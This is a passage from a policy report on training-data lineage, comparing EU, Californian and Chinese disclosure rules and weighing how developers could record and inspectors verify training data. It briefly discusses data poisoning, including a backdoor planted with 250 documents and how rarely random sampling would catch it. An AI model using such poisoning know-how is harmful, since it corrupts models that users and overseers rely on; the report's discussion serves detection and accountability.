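Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including the open ones, also has to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form. It covers all stages from pretraining to fine-tuning, and the detail varies with the source:

| Source of the data | What the developer publishes |
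|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are licences, and whether they cover text, images or other media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
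| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, with a description of any that aren't on the market |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers report total size by picking one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 10,000-fold range. The disclosure does not include the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources.

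These thresholds let developers leave many datasets unnamed. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, so a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 290 billion tokens. The 150,000 transcripts that taught Claude Opus 4 about Jones Foods would almost certainly have been too small to require naming.

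The treatment of Common Crawl may matter more. The Commission counts it as a public dataset, and the list of domains covers only pages crawled by the developer or on its behalf. A developer can therefore train on billions of pages from Common Crawl and disclose them with the dataset's name and a link.

The Commission defends the limits by saying that the Act requires only a summary and protects trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a domain that isn't on the list. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that the broad ranges significantly reduce the transparency needed to hold developers accountable. That criticism is fair if the aim is to audit a model's data. The summary is more useful to a rightsholder with a large website, because a complete list of the top 10% of domains could be very long.

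If the developer trains the model on further data that changes the summary's contents, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. If they can't find some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they can instead state and justify the gap.

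### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

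The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template for the public summary correctly. It won't check whether particular works were used in training, whereas drug inspectors do check individual records. A novelist who thinks a developer has concealed its use of her books in the summary has to pursue that herself, through mediation or the courts.

### California's law and the xAI lawsuit

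California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of this documentation as a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve topics.

The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it or used synthetic data. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range. The law sets no fine, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

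xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports its central argument, that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public". IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

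On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI data disclosure law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on its free speech or other constitutional claims (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, and xAI has appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

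Several groups have filed briefs on California's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that users need this information to make informed choices, and that a few large companies now control it. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, points out that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. The law stands until the appeals court rules, which CAIDP expected to happen before the end of 2026.

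xAI's argument seems weak against a summary that can give sizes in ranges. It would be stronger against a law that made developers publish a full list of sources with their proportions, but not against one that showed the list only to a regulator.

No federal law in the United States appears to require developers to record or publish the sources of their training data. The two best-known new state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mainly cover safety plans and incident reports.

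### China's standard asks for the source of each sample

China published several national standards on generative AI in April 2025, which took effect that November. The most detailed on lineage is GB/T 45652, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued with one other body. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public.

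A developer that collects data from a website should record the web address. For data from another organisation, it should record the dataset's name and source and keep the contract or licence. For data from its own users, it should keep their authorisation and record the name of the service and an identifier for each user. If it fine-tunes a model on text generated by an AI service, it should record the provider, the version, the date it obtained the text and an identifier for the data.

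These details should stay with the data. The standard specifies the metadata for each sample, which for samples from the web includes the address of the sample or of the page it was on. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training standards* treats this as an obligation for all samples, and assessors have to find the metadata on the samples they check. However, the clause applies to developers "when" they add metadata, so it could be read as optional. Developers should also divide training data into labelled batches so that the content remains traceable.

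Assessors draw at least 1,000 random samples for each type of data source and look at the metadata. This is a good test of record-keeping, because if 1% of samples lacked an address, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. It is much less likely to find poisoned data. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among a billion, a draw of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of including any of them. The standard recommends a separate search for poisoned data, but an assessor can pass a developer that doesn't do one.

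The source records can help a security team trace an attack, but they can also help a government control what models learn, a use that many Western supporters of lineage would dislike. A developer must not use a source if a check finds that more than 5% of its content is "illegal or harmful", which includes violations of "core socialist values".

GB/T 45652, like all standards with the GB/T prefix, is recommended, not mandatory. But China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to explain the source, scale and type of their training data when regulators ask. Services that could influence public opinion must also file with the authorities before launch. According to CSET's translation, a companion standard, GB/T 45654, supports that filing work and refers to GB/T 45652 for details on training data. Companies that want approval therefore have good reason to follow both standards.

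It is hard to tell how many do. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, which introduces the translation, casts doubt on whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The results of assessments under GB/T 45652 aren't public in the way the EU summaries are.

### Voluntary guidance and file formats

No agency enforces *AI Data Security*, the security agencies' advice of May 2025, but it goes further than most of the laws on one point. It recommends that people who compile datasets from web links attach a hash to each item. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A developer that downloads the item a year later can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. The web address alone can't show this, because the owner may have edited the page or someone else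 may have bought the domain.

Industry groups have mostly worked on common formats, so that one company's software can read another's records:

- The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024. They give each dataset a set of fields on its source, its provenance and its permitted uses.
- Croissant, which the industry body MLCommons released the same year, describes a dataset's files and the structure of the records inside them. It can include a hash for each file.
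- A bill of materials for AI is a parts list for a model. The two main formats for software parts lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both now include datasets, so a developer can record that a certain model was trained on a certain dataset.

These formats would save a regulator from reading many differently organised PDFs. They don't ensure that the contents are true or complete, since a developer can fill in every field of a bill of materials with "web crawl, 2025". They also work best for data that comes as a tidy package from a named supplier, and most pretraining text doesn't come that way.

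### What developers disclose in practice

Voluntary disclosure has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions on how companies acquire data and covered several secretive companies for the first time. But training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that they also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024.

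Developers were also slow to publish the public summaries the EU requires. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any. Some of this delay was lawful. Maynard, who compared the published summaries, notes that a developer whose models were all on the market before August 2025 didn't have to file any until 2027.

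The number of published summaries rose as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which searches for the summaries and grades them, had found 39 by 7 August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with another 46 models that AIAL thought should have one. In August the only Chinese developer it had found with a summary was MiniMax, but by December the list included Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. New models account for some of the increase, but the threat of fines probably helped, as it did when the ECB pressed banks on climate risk.

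The summaries give little detail. In August, most developers said that they used Common Crawl but not which version. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, and each holds different pages. None of the developers named the websites they crawled, although the template asks for them. Some of the wording was too vague to check. For example, one Microsoft summary said that the company "may use" a technique to filter illegal content, but not whether it did. Maynard found that every developer ticked the box for public datasets, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

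AIAL gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. Of the 64 it had graded by December, 49 got a C+ or lower for transparency and 53 did for usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta got better than a C+ for either. The top grades went to small developers of open models, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

AIAL wants fuller disclosure and designed the marking scheme itself, so a regulator might be more lenient. The high grades show that a developer can complete the template well, but not that this would be equally easy for a company with hundreds of private suppliers and a large business in users' data.

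A developer that discloses everything it knows may still pass on its suppliers' mistakes. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Longpre and others, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On the popular sites where developers download such datasets, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and more than half of those listed were wrong. The group later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of these had restrictive licences, but over 80% of all the content came from sources that restrict commercial use, so the original terms had been lost along the way.

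These audits are a few years old, and some of the labels have probably improved. But if a developer copies a wrong label from a hosting site into its documentation for the AI Office, comparing the two records won't reveal the error.

### Does any rule reach a single record?

The AI rules compare with the bank and clinical trial rules as follows:

| Rule | Smallest thing it traces | Who sees the record | Main penalty | Status in December 2026 |
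|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk data (ECB) | A column, for critical data | Supervisor | Extra capital, limits on business, fines | In use |
| Clinical trials (EU) | Each value and each change | Inspectors | Regulator disregards the data | In force |
| EU, high-risk AI | A dataset | Regulators and some assessors | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, technical records for general-purpose models | Not specified | Regulators, on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
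| EU, public summary | A large dataset or a website | Everyone | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
| California, AB 2013 | A dataset | Everyone | None of its own | In force, under appeal |
| China, GB/T 45652 | The source of each sample | Assessors | None of its own | In effect, voluntary |

Suppose a model's answer lists a poisonous mushroom as safe to eat, and investigators suspect the error came from a page on a small foraging blog. The California summary might mention only that the developer used public web pages. The EU summary would name the blog if the developer had crawled it directly and it was among the top 10% of domains, which is unlikely for a small blog. If the page came through Common Crawl, the EU summary would name Common Crawl instead. The technical records might include the page's address, but only if the developer had chosen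 to keep that much detail.

A developer that followed the Chinese standard could find the page by searching its samples for the blog's address, and could probably also identify the page's batch. But the standard doesn't require a download date or a hash for web pages, so if the blogger had since corrected the page, the address would lead to the harmless version. The developer would need its own stored copy to see the version used in training.

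The standard also doesn't require a history of changes to each sample, like the audit trail in a clinical trial. Under the standard, developers should log the name of the data they filtered, the method and the result. For fine-tuning data, they should also promptly delete the temporary files that filtering produces, which protects personal information but destroys material that could show what a filter removed by mistake.

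The EU could require this level of detail without passing a new law. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology develops, and an amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a set period, normally three months. The Commission could replace the vague word "provenance" with a list of what developers must record for each document, if it thought developers could keep such records.

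## Could developers meet a lineage rule built on these models?

AI developers could record what they train on and what they do to it for far less than the training itself costs. They often couldn't record who wrote the text, though. A bank signs its own loan contracts and a hospital measures its own patients, while a developer mostly copies text that strangers wrote, edited and copied from each other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues more generally that lineage and provenance were designed for collected data and have to be restated for AI.

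### The rules, item by item

| Bank or trial rule | Version for training data | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Banks fully trace critical data elements | Tiers, with more detail for data likely to affect the model more | Nobody knows in advance which documents will matter |
| An audit trail shows each change | A log of every filter and edit, with the software version | One program changes billions of documents, often without a readable reason |
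| The site keeps a source record | An archived copy of each item, with its hash | The copy shows what the developer downloaded, not who wrote it |
| A board member or investigator answers for the data | A named owner for each dataset | Nobody can read everything they sign for |

A bank chooses its critical data elements from how it calculates each important figure. A developer can't do this, because every document in pretraining slightly adjusts the same billions of numbers inside the model. The stage of training at which data is used is a rough guide to how much it matters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping question-and-answer data out of the main stage of pretraining, partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results. A rule could therefore require a full history for each item of fine-tuning data, a somewhat less detailed one for pretraining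 data that the developer picks by hand or repeats many times, and a minimal record for the rest of the web crawl.

Even the lowest of these tiers needs an address, a date and a hash for every document. Anthropic's researchers needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor, so a developer has no data as harmless as a loan officer's telephone number, which a bank can safely ignore.

The audit trail needs a different design, too. In a trial, a coordinator changes one reading and types a reason. When OLMo 3's training data was prepared, a single program cut 14% of the text from the web pages, mostly passages that appeared more than once. A developer can keep the input and the exact version of the program, and rerun it when someone asks, rather than store every page before and after such a step. This works only if the program gives the same result each time, which an AI model used as a filter may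 not do. The reason for a change is also hard to express. A log might show that a page scored 0.43 when it needed 0.5, but that explains little to anyone who doesn't have the model that gave the score.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a simpler log. At a minimum, it would cover the sources, collection method and licences of each component of the training data, the policies for filtering and deduplication, and the versions of the datasets that entered training. This log would be much easier to keep, but it would record Common Crawl as one component, without listing its individual pages.

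An investigator who signs for a trial site can check the patient charts, but the owner of a pretraining dataset with 15 billion documents would need about 475 years to look at each one for a second. The owner could still sign for the process, confirming that the logs were complete, the filters ran as described and someone investigated the warnings. A bank's board member gives a similar kind of assurance.

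Clinical trial sponsors lock a trial's database before they analyse it, and AI developers could adopt this practice almost unchanged. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that they froze the list of datasets before each stage of pretraining the second generation of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public universities and a national supercomputing centre. Their software planned the order of the documents from the whole list, so changing the list partway through a stage would have skipped some documents and repeated others without warning.

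### Three terabytes

The manifest, which lists every item with its hash, source and processing history, would be surprisingly small. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the Swiss team trained its first models on 15 trillion tokens. At about 1,000 tokens a document, a developer using that much data would have 15 billion documents to list. That length is realistic, because the collection AI2 drew OLMo 3's pretraining data from averages about 930 tokens a document.

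An entry of 200 bytes has room for a 32-byte hash, a web address of about 100 characters, the date of download, and short codes for the filters and their scores. The whole manifest then takes up

15 billion × 200 bytes = 3 trillion bytes, or 3 terabytes,

which fits on one hard disk. Computing the hashes adds little work. AI2 already hashed the text of its web documents to find exact copies.

Archived copies of the text would take more space. OLMo 3's cleaned web pages came to 36.5 terabytes for about 8 trillion tokens, so 15 trillion tokens would need just under 70 terabytes. At $25 per terabyte a month, storage would cost less than $2,000 a month. By comparison, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their largest model cost about $2.75 million in computing time. The original pages include layout code and take up much more space than the extracted text. Common Crawl already keeps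 the pages it collected, but a developer would have to store the pages from its own crawler.

The record of discarded documents would be the largest part of the manifest. AI2 started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept about one in 26. A list of all of them, at 200 bytes per document, would take about 50 terabytes, which is affordable to store. Finding out enough about each document to complete its entry would be harder.

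### Pretraining on pages without authors

A hash and an archived copy solve the problem of pages that change or disappear, but they don't identify an anonymous author or show whether a named author copied the text from somewhere else. In ALCOA's terms, the record can be contemporaneous and legible, but developers often can't make it attributable, even with better logs.

Even a bare web address is useful. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. The Swiss team collected these files in January 2025 from the largest sites in its data and applied the owners' latest wishes to everything crawled since 2013. This removed an estimated 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team could do this only because the older datasets had kept each page's address. For the second generation, some image datasets had kept only the address of the company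 hosting the picture. Xu and colleagues sensibly recorded that they couldn't check the owner's wishes in those cases.

How burdensome a rule is depends largely on how it treats such gaps. One of the image datasets, MINT-1T, does keep page addresses. Xu and colleagues estimate that excluding images from sites known to have opted out removes about 2% of it. Keeping only images from sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. A lineage rule that required developers to disclose such gaps would only add record-keeping, but one that banned all data with an incomplete history could exclude most of a dataset.

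Deduplication makes it harder to find the original version of a text. AI2's first filters left about 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies reduced these to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. From each group of near-copies, AI2 kept the one the crawler had downloaded most recently. A manifest could keep the addresses of the 29 billion discarded copies in about 3 terabytes. An investigator could then search for the earliest version, although the earliest one in the crawl isn't always the original.

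The manifest also has to show how often the model trained on each document. AI2 discarded the worst web pages and repeated the best up to seven times, in proportions it chose by training many small test models. The training mixes it published are reconstructions of what its software sampled during the real runs. A trial inspector would be unhappy with a record made afterwards. A developer can avoid the problem by saving the sampling plan before the run starts.

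Old datasets are the hardest to trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, have metadata that identifies their training data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected 12,514 dataset names from such metadata and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. They also found that 96.5% of 1,015 datasets labelled with common permissive licences lacked the licence text. Many of the nearly two million models on Hugging Face are experiments, so these figures are weak evidence about large companies' private records. But large companies also use public datasets, and they can't recover a history that the compilers never recorded.

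### Fine-tuning data is easy to list and hard to trace

Supporters of a lineage rule might reasonably want to start with fine-tuning, which uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that OLMo 3 used 23.7 terabytes of data in the main stage of pretraining and 180 gigabytes after pretraining, less than a hundredth as much. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 32 terabytes and 150 gigabytes.

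People could read some fine-tuning sets in full. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an OLMo 3 recipe with 2.1 million examples of good answers and 150,000 preference pairs, which teach the model to favour one answer over another. Twenty people could spend a minute on each of the good answers in about a year. They wouldn't have time to check difficult mathematics, but they would notice many nonsensical answers.

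The origins of these examples are much harder to trace. About 300,000 of the 2.1 million come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, so they originated with anonymous users and a closed model. This kind of reuse is normal, and *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes fine-tuning data made entirely from scratch as scarce.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, measured how far the reuse goes. They started with 83 popular datasets used to train models after pretraining. AI agents traced their sources by reading the papers, web pages and code repositories describing them, and people checked the links the agents were unsure of. The 83 datasets led back to a network of 430, joined by 971 links, most of which nobody had documented in a standard form. Mathematics datasets had the longest histories, averaging nearly three steps, because compilers keep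 rewriting the same few collections of problems.

Compilers who don't know these histories make avoidable mistakes. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, took in the same source by more than one route, and 46% of its content was redundant. Another, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. The questions came in with older datasets, so a model trained on Caco-1.3M could score well on Omni-Math partly by remembering them. Li and colleagues found some leakage from tests in 19 of the 83 datasets. Their map can't include a source that no document mentions, so the true network is probably larger.

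Much of the fine-tuning data at large companies isn't public and comes from labelling contractors or data sellers. The trial rules on contractors are a good model for this data. Like a trial sponsor, a developer could write a right to inspect the work into the contract. It could also require the contractor to supply, for each answer, a code for the worker, the time, and the version of the instructions. A worker might still paste in a chatbot's answer, and the record would then wrongly show a human author. A seller may also refuse to name its own suppliers. Sponsors must turn away software vendors that won't show their test records. If AI developers had to turn away secretive data sellers in the same way, they would have to give up some of the data they now buy.

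Developers can therefore keep a complete list and a log of changes more easily for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. Tracing each item to its origin isn't clearly easier, though. A page from Common Crawl at least has an address and a date, while a mathematics problem in a fine-tuning set may have passed through several datasets and two or three models.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generates part of the training data during the run, so an archive of sources compiled beforehand can't include it.

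A useful record would include the task, the attempt, the score, and the versions of the model and the grader. The grader deserves the most attention because, if it accepts wrong answers, all its scores become unreliable, like readings from a faulty blood pressure cuff. An inspector might therefore want the results of the grader's latest tests, much as EMA wants the date of a device's last calibration.

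Some of these conditions suit lineage well. The training system handles every attempt, so it can log each one automatically as it happens. The developer also controls the tasks and the grader. But the volume of records may be much larger than the list of tasks suggests, because the model can attempt each task many times. A developer could keep every score but only a sample of the full attempts, though it might then lack an attempt that an investigator needs. If the model browses the web or uses other live services during training, the developer also has to save what the model saw there.

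The answers used in preference training often come from other models and can be just as hard to trace later. The Apertus team published its pool of scored model answers for this stage and the pairs it built from them. A public project can therefore publish such records, but a company may regard its graders and tasks as its most valuable secrets.

### Text from other companies' models

AI2 used a model to turn Reddit posts into 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, so each item's lineage includes both someone's post and a model. By AI2's labels, about 58% of the data in OLMo 3's mid-training, a shorter stage after the main pretraining, was synthetic. The synthetic data included reasoning generated by Alibaba's QwQ and a small amount by Google's closed Gemini.

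The developer can record the prompt, the model's name and version, the settings and the date, but may be unable to repeat the step later because companies update and withdraw their models. It also can't label text it doesn't recognise as synthetic. A crawler that downloads a blog post written by a chatbot records the blog's address as it would for any other post. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) avoided model-written text when they built a large dataset from openly licensed sources, partly because nobody has settled what licence such text can carry if the model was trained on unlicensed work.

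Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives some developers a reason to hide these histories. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and the ways it had disguised its requests. The agencies recognised distillation itself as a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But some American developers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

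If the accusations are true, a company that honestly followed China's voluntary standard on recording such sources would create evidence against itself. It could easily put "internal model" in the source field instead. The American provider might be able to disprove that entry from its usage logs, but only if it could connect the disguised accounts to the company. Researchers are also trying to identify a text's parent model from the text itself. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) applies one such method to three openly available models that learned to reason from other models' outputs.

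A lineage duty would work fairly well for the ordinary, permitted use of synthetic data. For forbidden distillation, it would mostly add a false statement to the original offence, though that might still help a prosecutor.

### What open developers have managed

The best evidence that developers can keep detailed records comes from those who publish them. AI2 released OLMo 3's training data and the programs that prepared it. The Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5 published a list of the model's datasets with their exact versions and licences. AI2 made another release like OLMo 3's at the end of November 2026, this time for five small models. According to its *Introducing Olmicro*, AI2 published the models' training data and 1,707 copies of the models saved at different points in training.

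Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, shows that documentation is possible at a large scale. But the open projects chose mainly public data. They don't have to protect a company's training recipe or keep private suppliers' secrets, and they handle much less user data than the operator of a popular chatbot. They also depend on other people's work. Apertus used web datasets that other teams had already extracted and filtered, so the quality of its lineage record depends partly on how well those teams documented their work.

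Fully open models are also weaker than the leading closed ones. Xu and colleagues say fully open models are increasingly rare and trail even models whose developers publish the weights but not the data. Olmicro's largest model is very small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The two models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which date from 2023.

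Most of this gap has causes other than record-keeping. Public projects have smaller budgets, and some refuse data that companies use. Apertus excluded data from sites that opted out, and the Common Pile excluded everything not openly licensed. Refusing data can weaken a model, whereas recording where data came from has no direct effect on what the model learns. Olmicro's largest model roughly matches SmolLM3 on AI2's tests after training on less than half as many tokens, so careful documentation is at least compatible with efficient training. If a company objects to lineage rules because open models perform worse, its objection actually applies to restrictions on data.

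### Secrets, lawsuits and personal data

Developers' most public objection is that their data is a trade secret. xAI has so far failed to block California's law on that ground, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes xAI's property claim as too abstract.

A full manifest would contain much more valuable information than California's summary does. Together with the sampling plan, it would show how the developer put its training data together. The usual proposal is to file the record confidentially, so that only the regulator sees it. But a regulator that collected every developer's manifest would be an attractive target for spies. Inspectors could instead examine the records on the developer's own systems, with read-only access, as they do in clinical trials. This would answer most of the objection about competitors.

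Confidential filing gives developers less protection against copyright claims, because a court can order them to hand over relevant records to an author who sues, whether or not those records are public. Archived copies may add to the risk. Jewitt and colleagues note that American litigation and the US Copyright Office have paid attention to whether developers retain copies of protected works. Kandpal and colleagues mention that copyright complaints have led to takedowns of public datasets such as the Pile. Perversely, then, open developers have more to fear than secretive ones. A duty that applied to everyone would reduce this disadvantage, and lawmakers could add a rule that keeping a required archive doesn't itself infringe copyright. Copyright owners would probably object that companies shouldn't be specially protected for keeping works they had no right to copy.

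Privacy law conflicts with the audit trail more directly. A trial's audit trail keeps the old value after every change. If an AI developer removes an email address from a document, a log that kept the address would defeat the purpose. *Apertus* describes replacing personal details such as email addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. The log can record that replacement without recording the original.

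Removing whole documents is trickier. AI2 used two models to find PDFs with sensitive personal information and removed nearly 8 million of them. A list of their web addresses would help an auditor check the filter, but it would also show where to find documents that may include people's bank statements. EU law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances and limits how long companies may keep it. A developer could delete the text and address and keep the hash, the date and the reason for removal. Even a hash can sometimes be used to identify a short or predictable text, so this record would need protection too. This is easier in clinical trials because patients consent to inspections and the sponsor knows them only by codes. People whose data appears in a web crawl usually haven't agreed to either arrangement.

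### Starting with new data

Phasing in the rule could spare developers much of the cost of reconstructing the history of old data. From a given date, developers would log each new item as they collected, bought or generated it, and freeze the list of datasets before each stage of training. For older datasets, they would record in the manifest when and from whom they got the data, add a hash of the contents, and state that the earlier history was unknown. They would then trace the old data most likely to affect the model, beginning with fine-tuning sets. German banks want their supervisor to phase in lineage requirements similarly.

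Developers can also add lineage records more easily than banks can. A bank has to repair systems that process payments all day, which is one reason so few banks have complied fully. A developer prepares data for a new model in separate runs and often rebuilds its software for each generation, so it can add a log at the next rebuild.

A duty that covers only new data is weak because developers keep training models on old data. OLMo 3 appeared in late 2025, but its web pages came from 104 Common Crawl collections ending in December 2024, and its Wikipedia text dated from March 2023. If a rule exempted everything collected before 2027, most of a new model's pretraining data could stay exempt for years. Developers might also relabel new data as old. Requiring a hash of every old dataset by the rule's starting date would prevent most relabelling, because datasets with later additions would not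 match those hashes.

For small developers, the main burden is staff time. Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, checked the 1,000 largest websites in its web data by hand and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that published their own openly licensed material. They warn that the data may still include some wrongly licensed work. A three-person company couldn't do this for each model, so a rule could exempt it from the human checks while still requiring the automatic log.

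Most small developers also fine-tune someone else's model on a modest amount of data. They could list their own data in full and name the exact version of the model they started from, but only the original developer could supply the rest. Shared datasets could save even more work, because if the compilers of a popular web dataset published a manifest, every developer that used the dataset unchanged could cite its hash instead of documenting the data again.

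## How could an inspector check that a training record is true?

A developer could keep a tidy manifest, with an entry for every document, and then train its model on something else. In a clinical trial, an inspector can ask the hospital for the patient's chart. A training run has no equivalent of the hospital, because the developer writes the record, owns the computers and holds the finished model. An inspector has to establish three things about the record:

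- nobody has altered it since the developer made it;
- the developer trained the model on the data it lists;
- the developer trained the model on nothing else.

An inspector can check for alterations reliably and with little work. Checking that the developer used the listed data is possible but takes more work, and researchers have tested it only on small models. Ruling out extra data is hardest, and no method in use can exclude a small addition.

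### Fixing the list in advance

The manifest already contains a hash of each document. A hash tree condenses all of these into a single hash. With eight documents, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each document, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It does the same again to get two, and once more to get one, called the root.

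The root is only 32 bytes long. The developer sends it to the regulator before training starts, which commits the developer to the list without revealing what is on it. If anyone later changes a comma in one document, that document's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose the inspector later asks for document 6. The developer supplies it with three hashes, covering document 5, documents 7 and 8 together, and documents 1 to 4 together. The inspector hashes document 6, joins the result to the hash of document 5 and hashes the pair. The inspector then repeats this step with the hash for documents 7 and 8, and again with the one for documents 1 to 4. If the final hash matches the root that the regulator has on file, document 6 was on the original list, because nobody knows a practical way to forge a different document that gives the same root.

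Each extra hash doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for 8 documents, ten for 1,024, and 34 for about 17 billion. For a manifest of 15 billion documents, the proof for one document is therefore

34 hashes × 32 bytes = 1,088 bytes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

An inspector could check 1,000 random documents with about a megabyte of hashes. It would be sensible to build the hash tree from whole manifest entries, so that the developer can't later rewrite a document's source or filtering history either.

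A developer that sends the root after training could have invented the whole list the day before. Even a root sent on time shows only what the developer listed, and is no evidence that the developer used the listed data.

### Signing each step

Before training, the data passes through many programs, and the inspector may want to check those steps too. Software companies have a similar problem with the programs they ship, and AI developers can borrow their tools. With in-toto, an open framework, whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. A filtering step might take in a file with hash A and produce one with hash B. The next step's statement should list B as its input, and if it lists a different hash, the inspector knows the chain has a gap.

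SLSA, a related standard, grades how hard such records are to forge. At its higher levels, a separate build service has to generate and sign the record, so a programmer can't simply write one. Model signing adds a signature to the finished model's files so a user can detect a swapped or damaged copy.

These signatures identify who vouched for a record and reveal later changes to it. They don't stop a developer from signing a false statement.

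Secure hardware can do some of the signing instead of the developer. In a process called attestation, some processors hash the program they are about to run and sign that hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An inspector who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a particular program read a particular dataset, without seeing the dataset. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine attestation with signed records of each step and a transparency log, a list that people can add to but can't secretly edit. They built a prototype and tried it on two example pipelines. All three researchers work for Intel, which makes chips with these features.

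In principle, this approach could also rule out extra data. The attested training program would reject any document that wasn't in the committed hash tree. It would start from random weights or from the output of an earlier attested stage, and sign a hash of the weights it produced. If these records formed an unbroken chain from the random weights to the model that customers use, no other data could have been used to train it.

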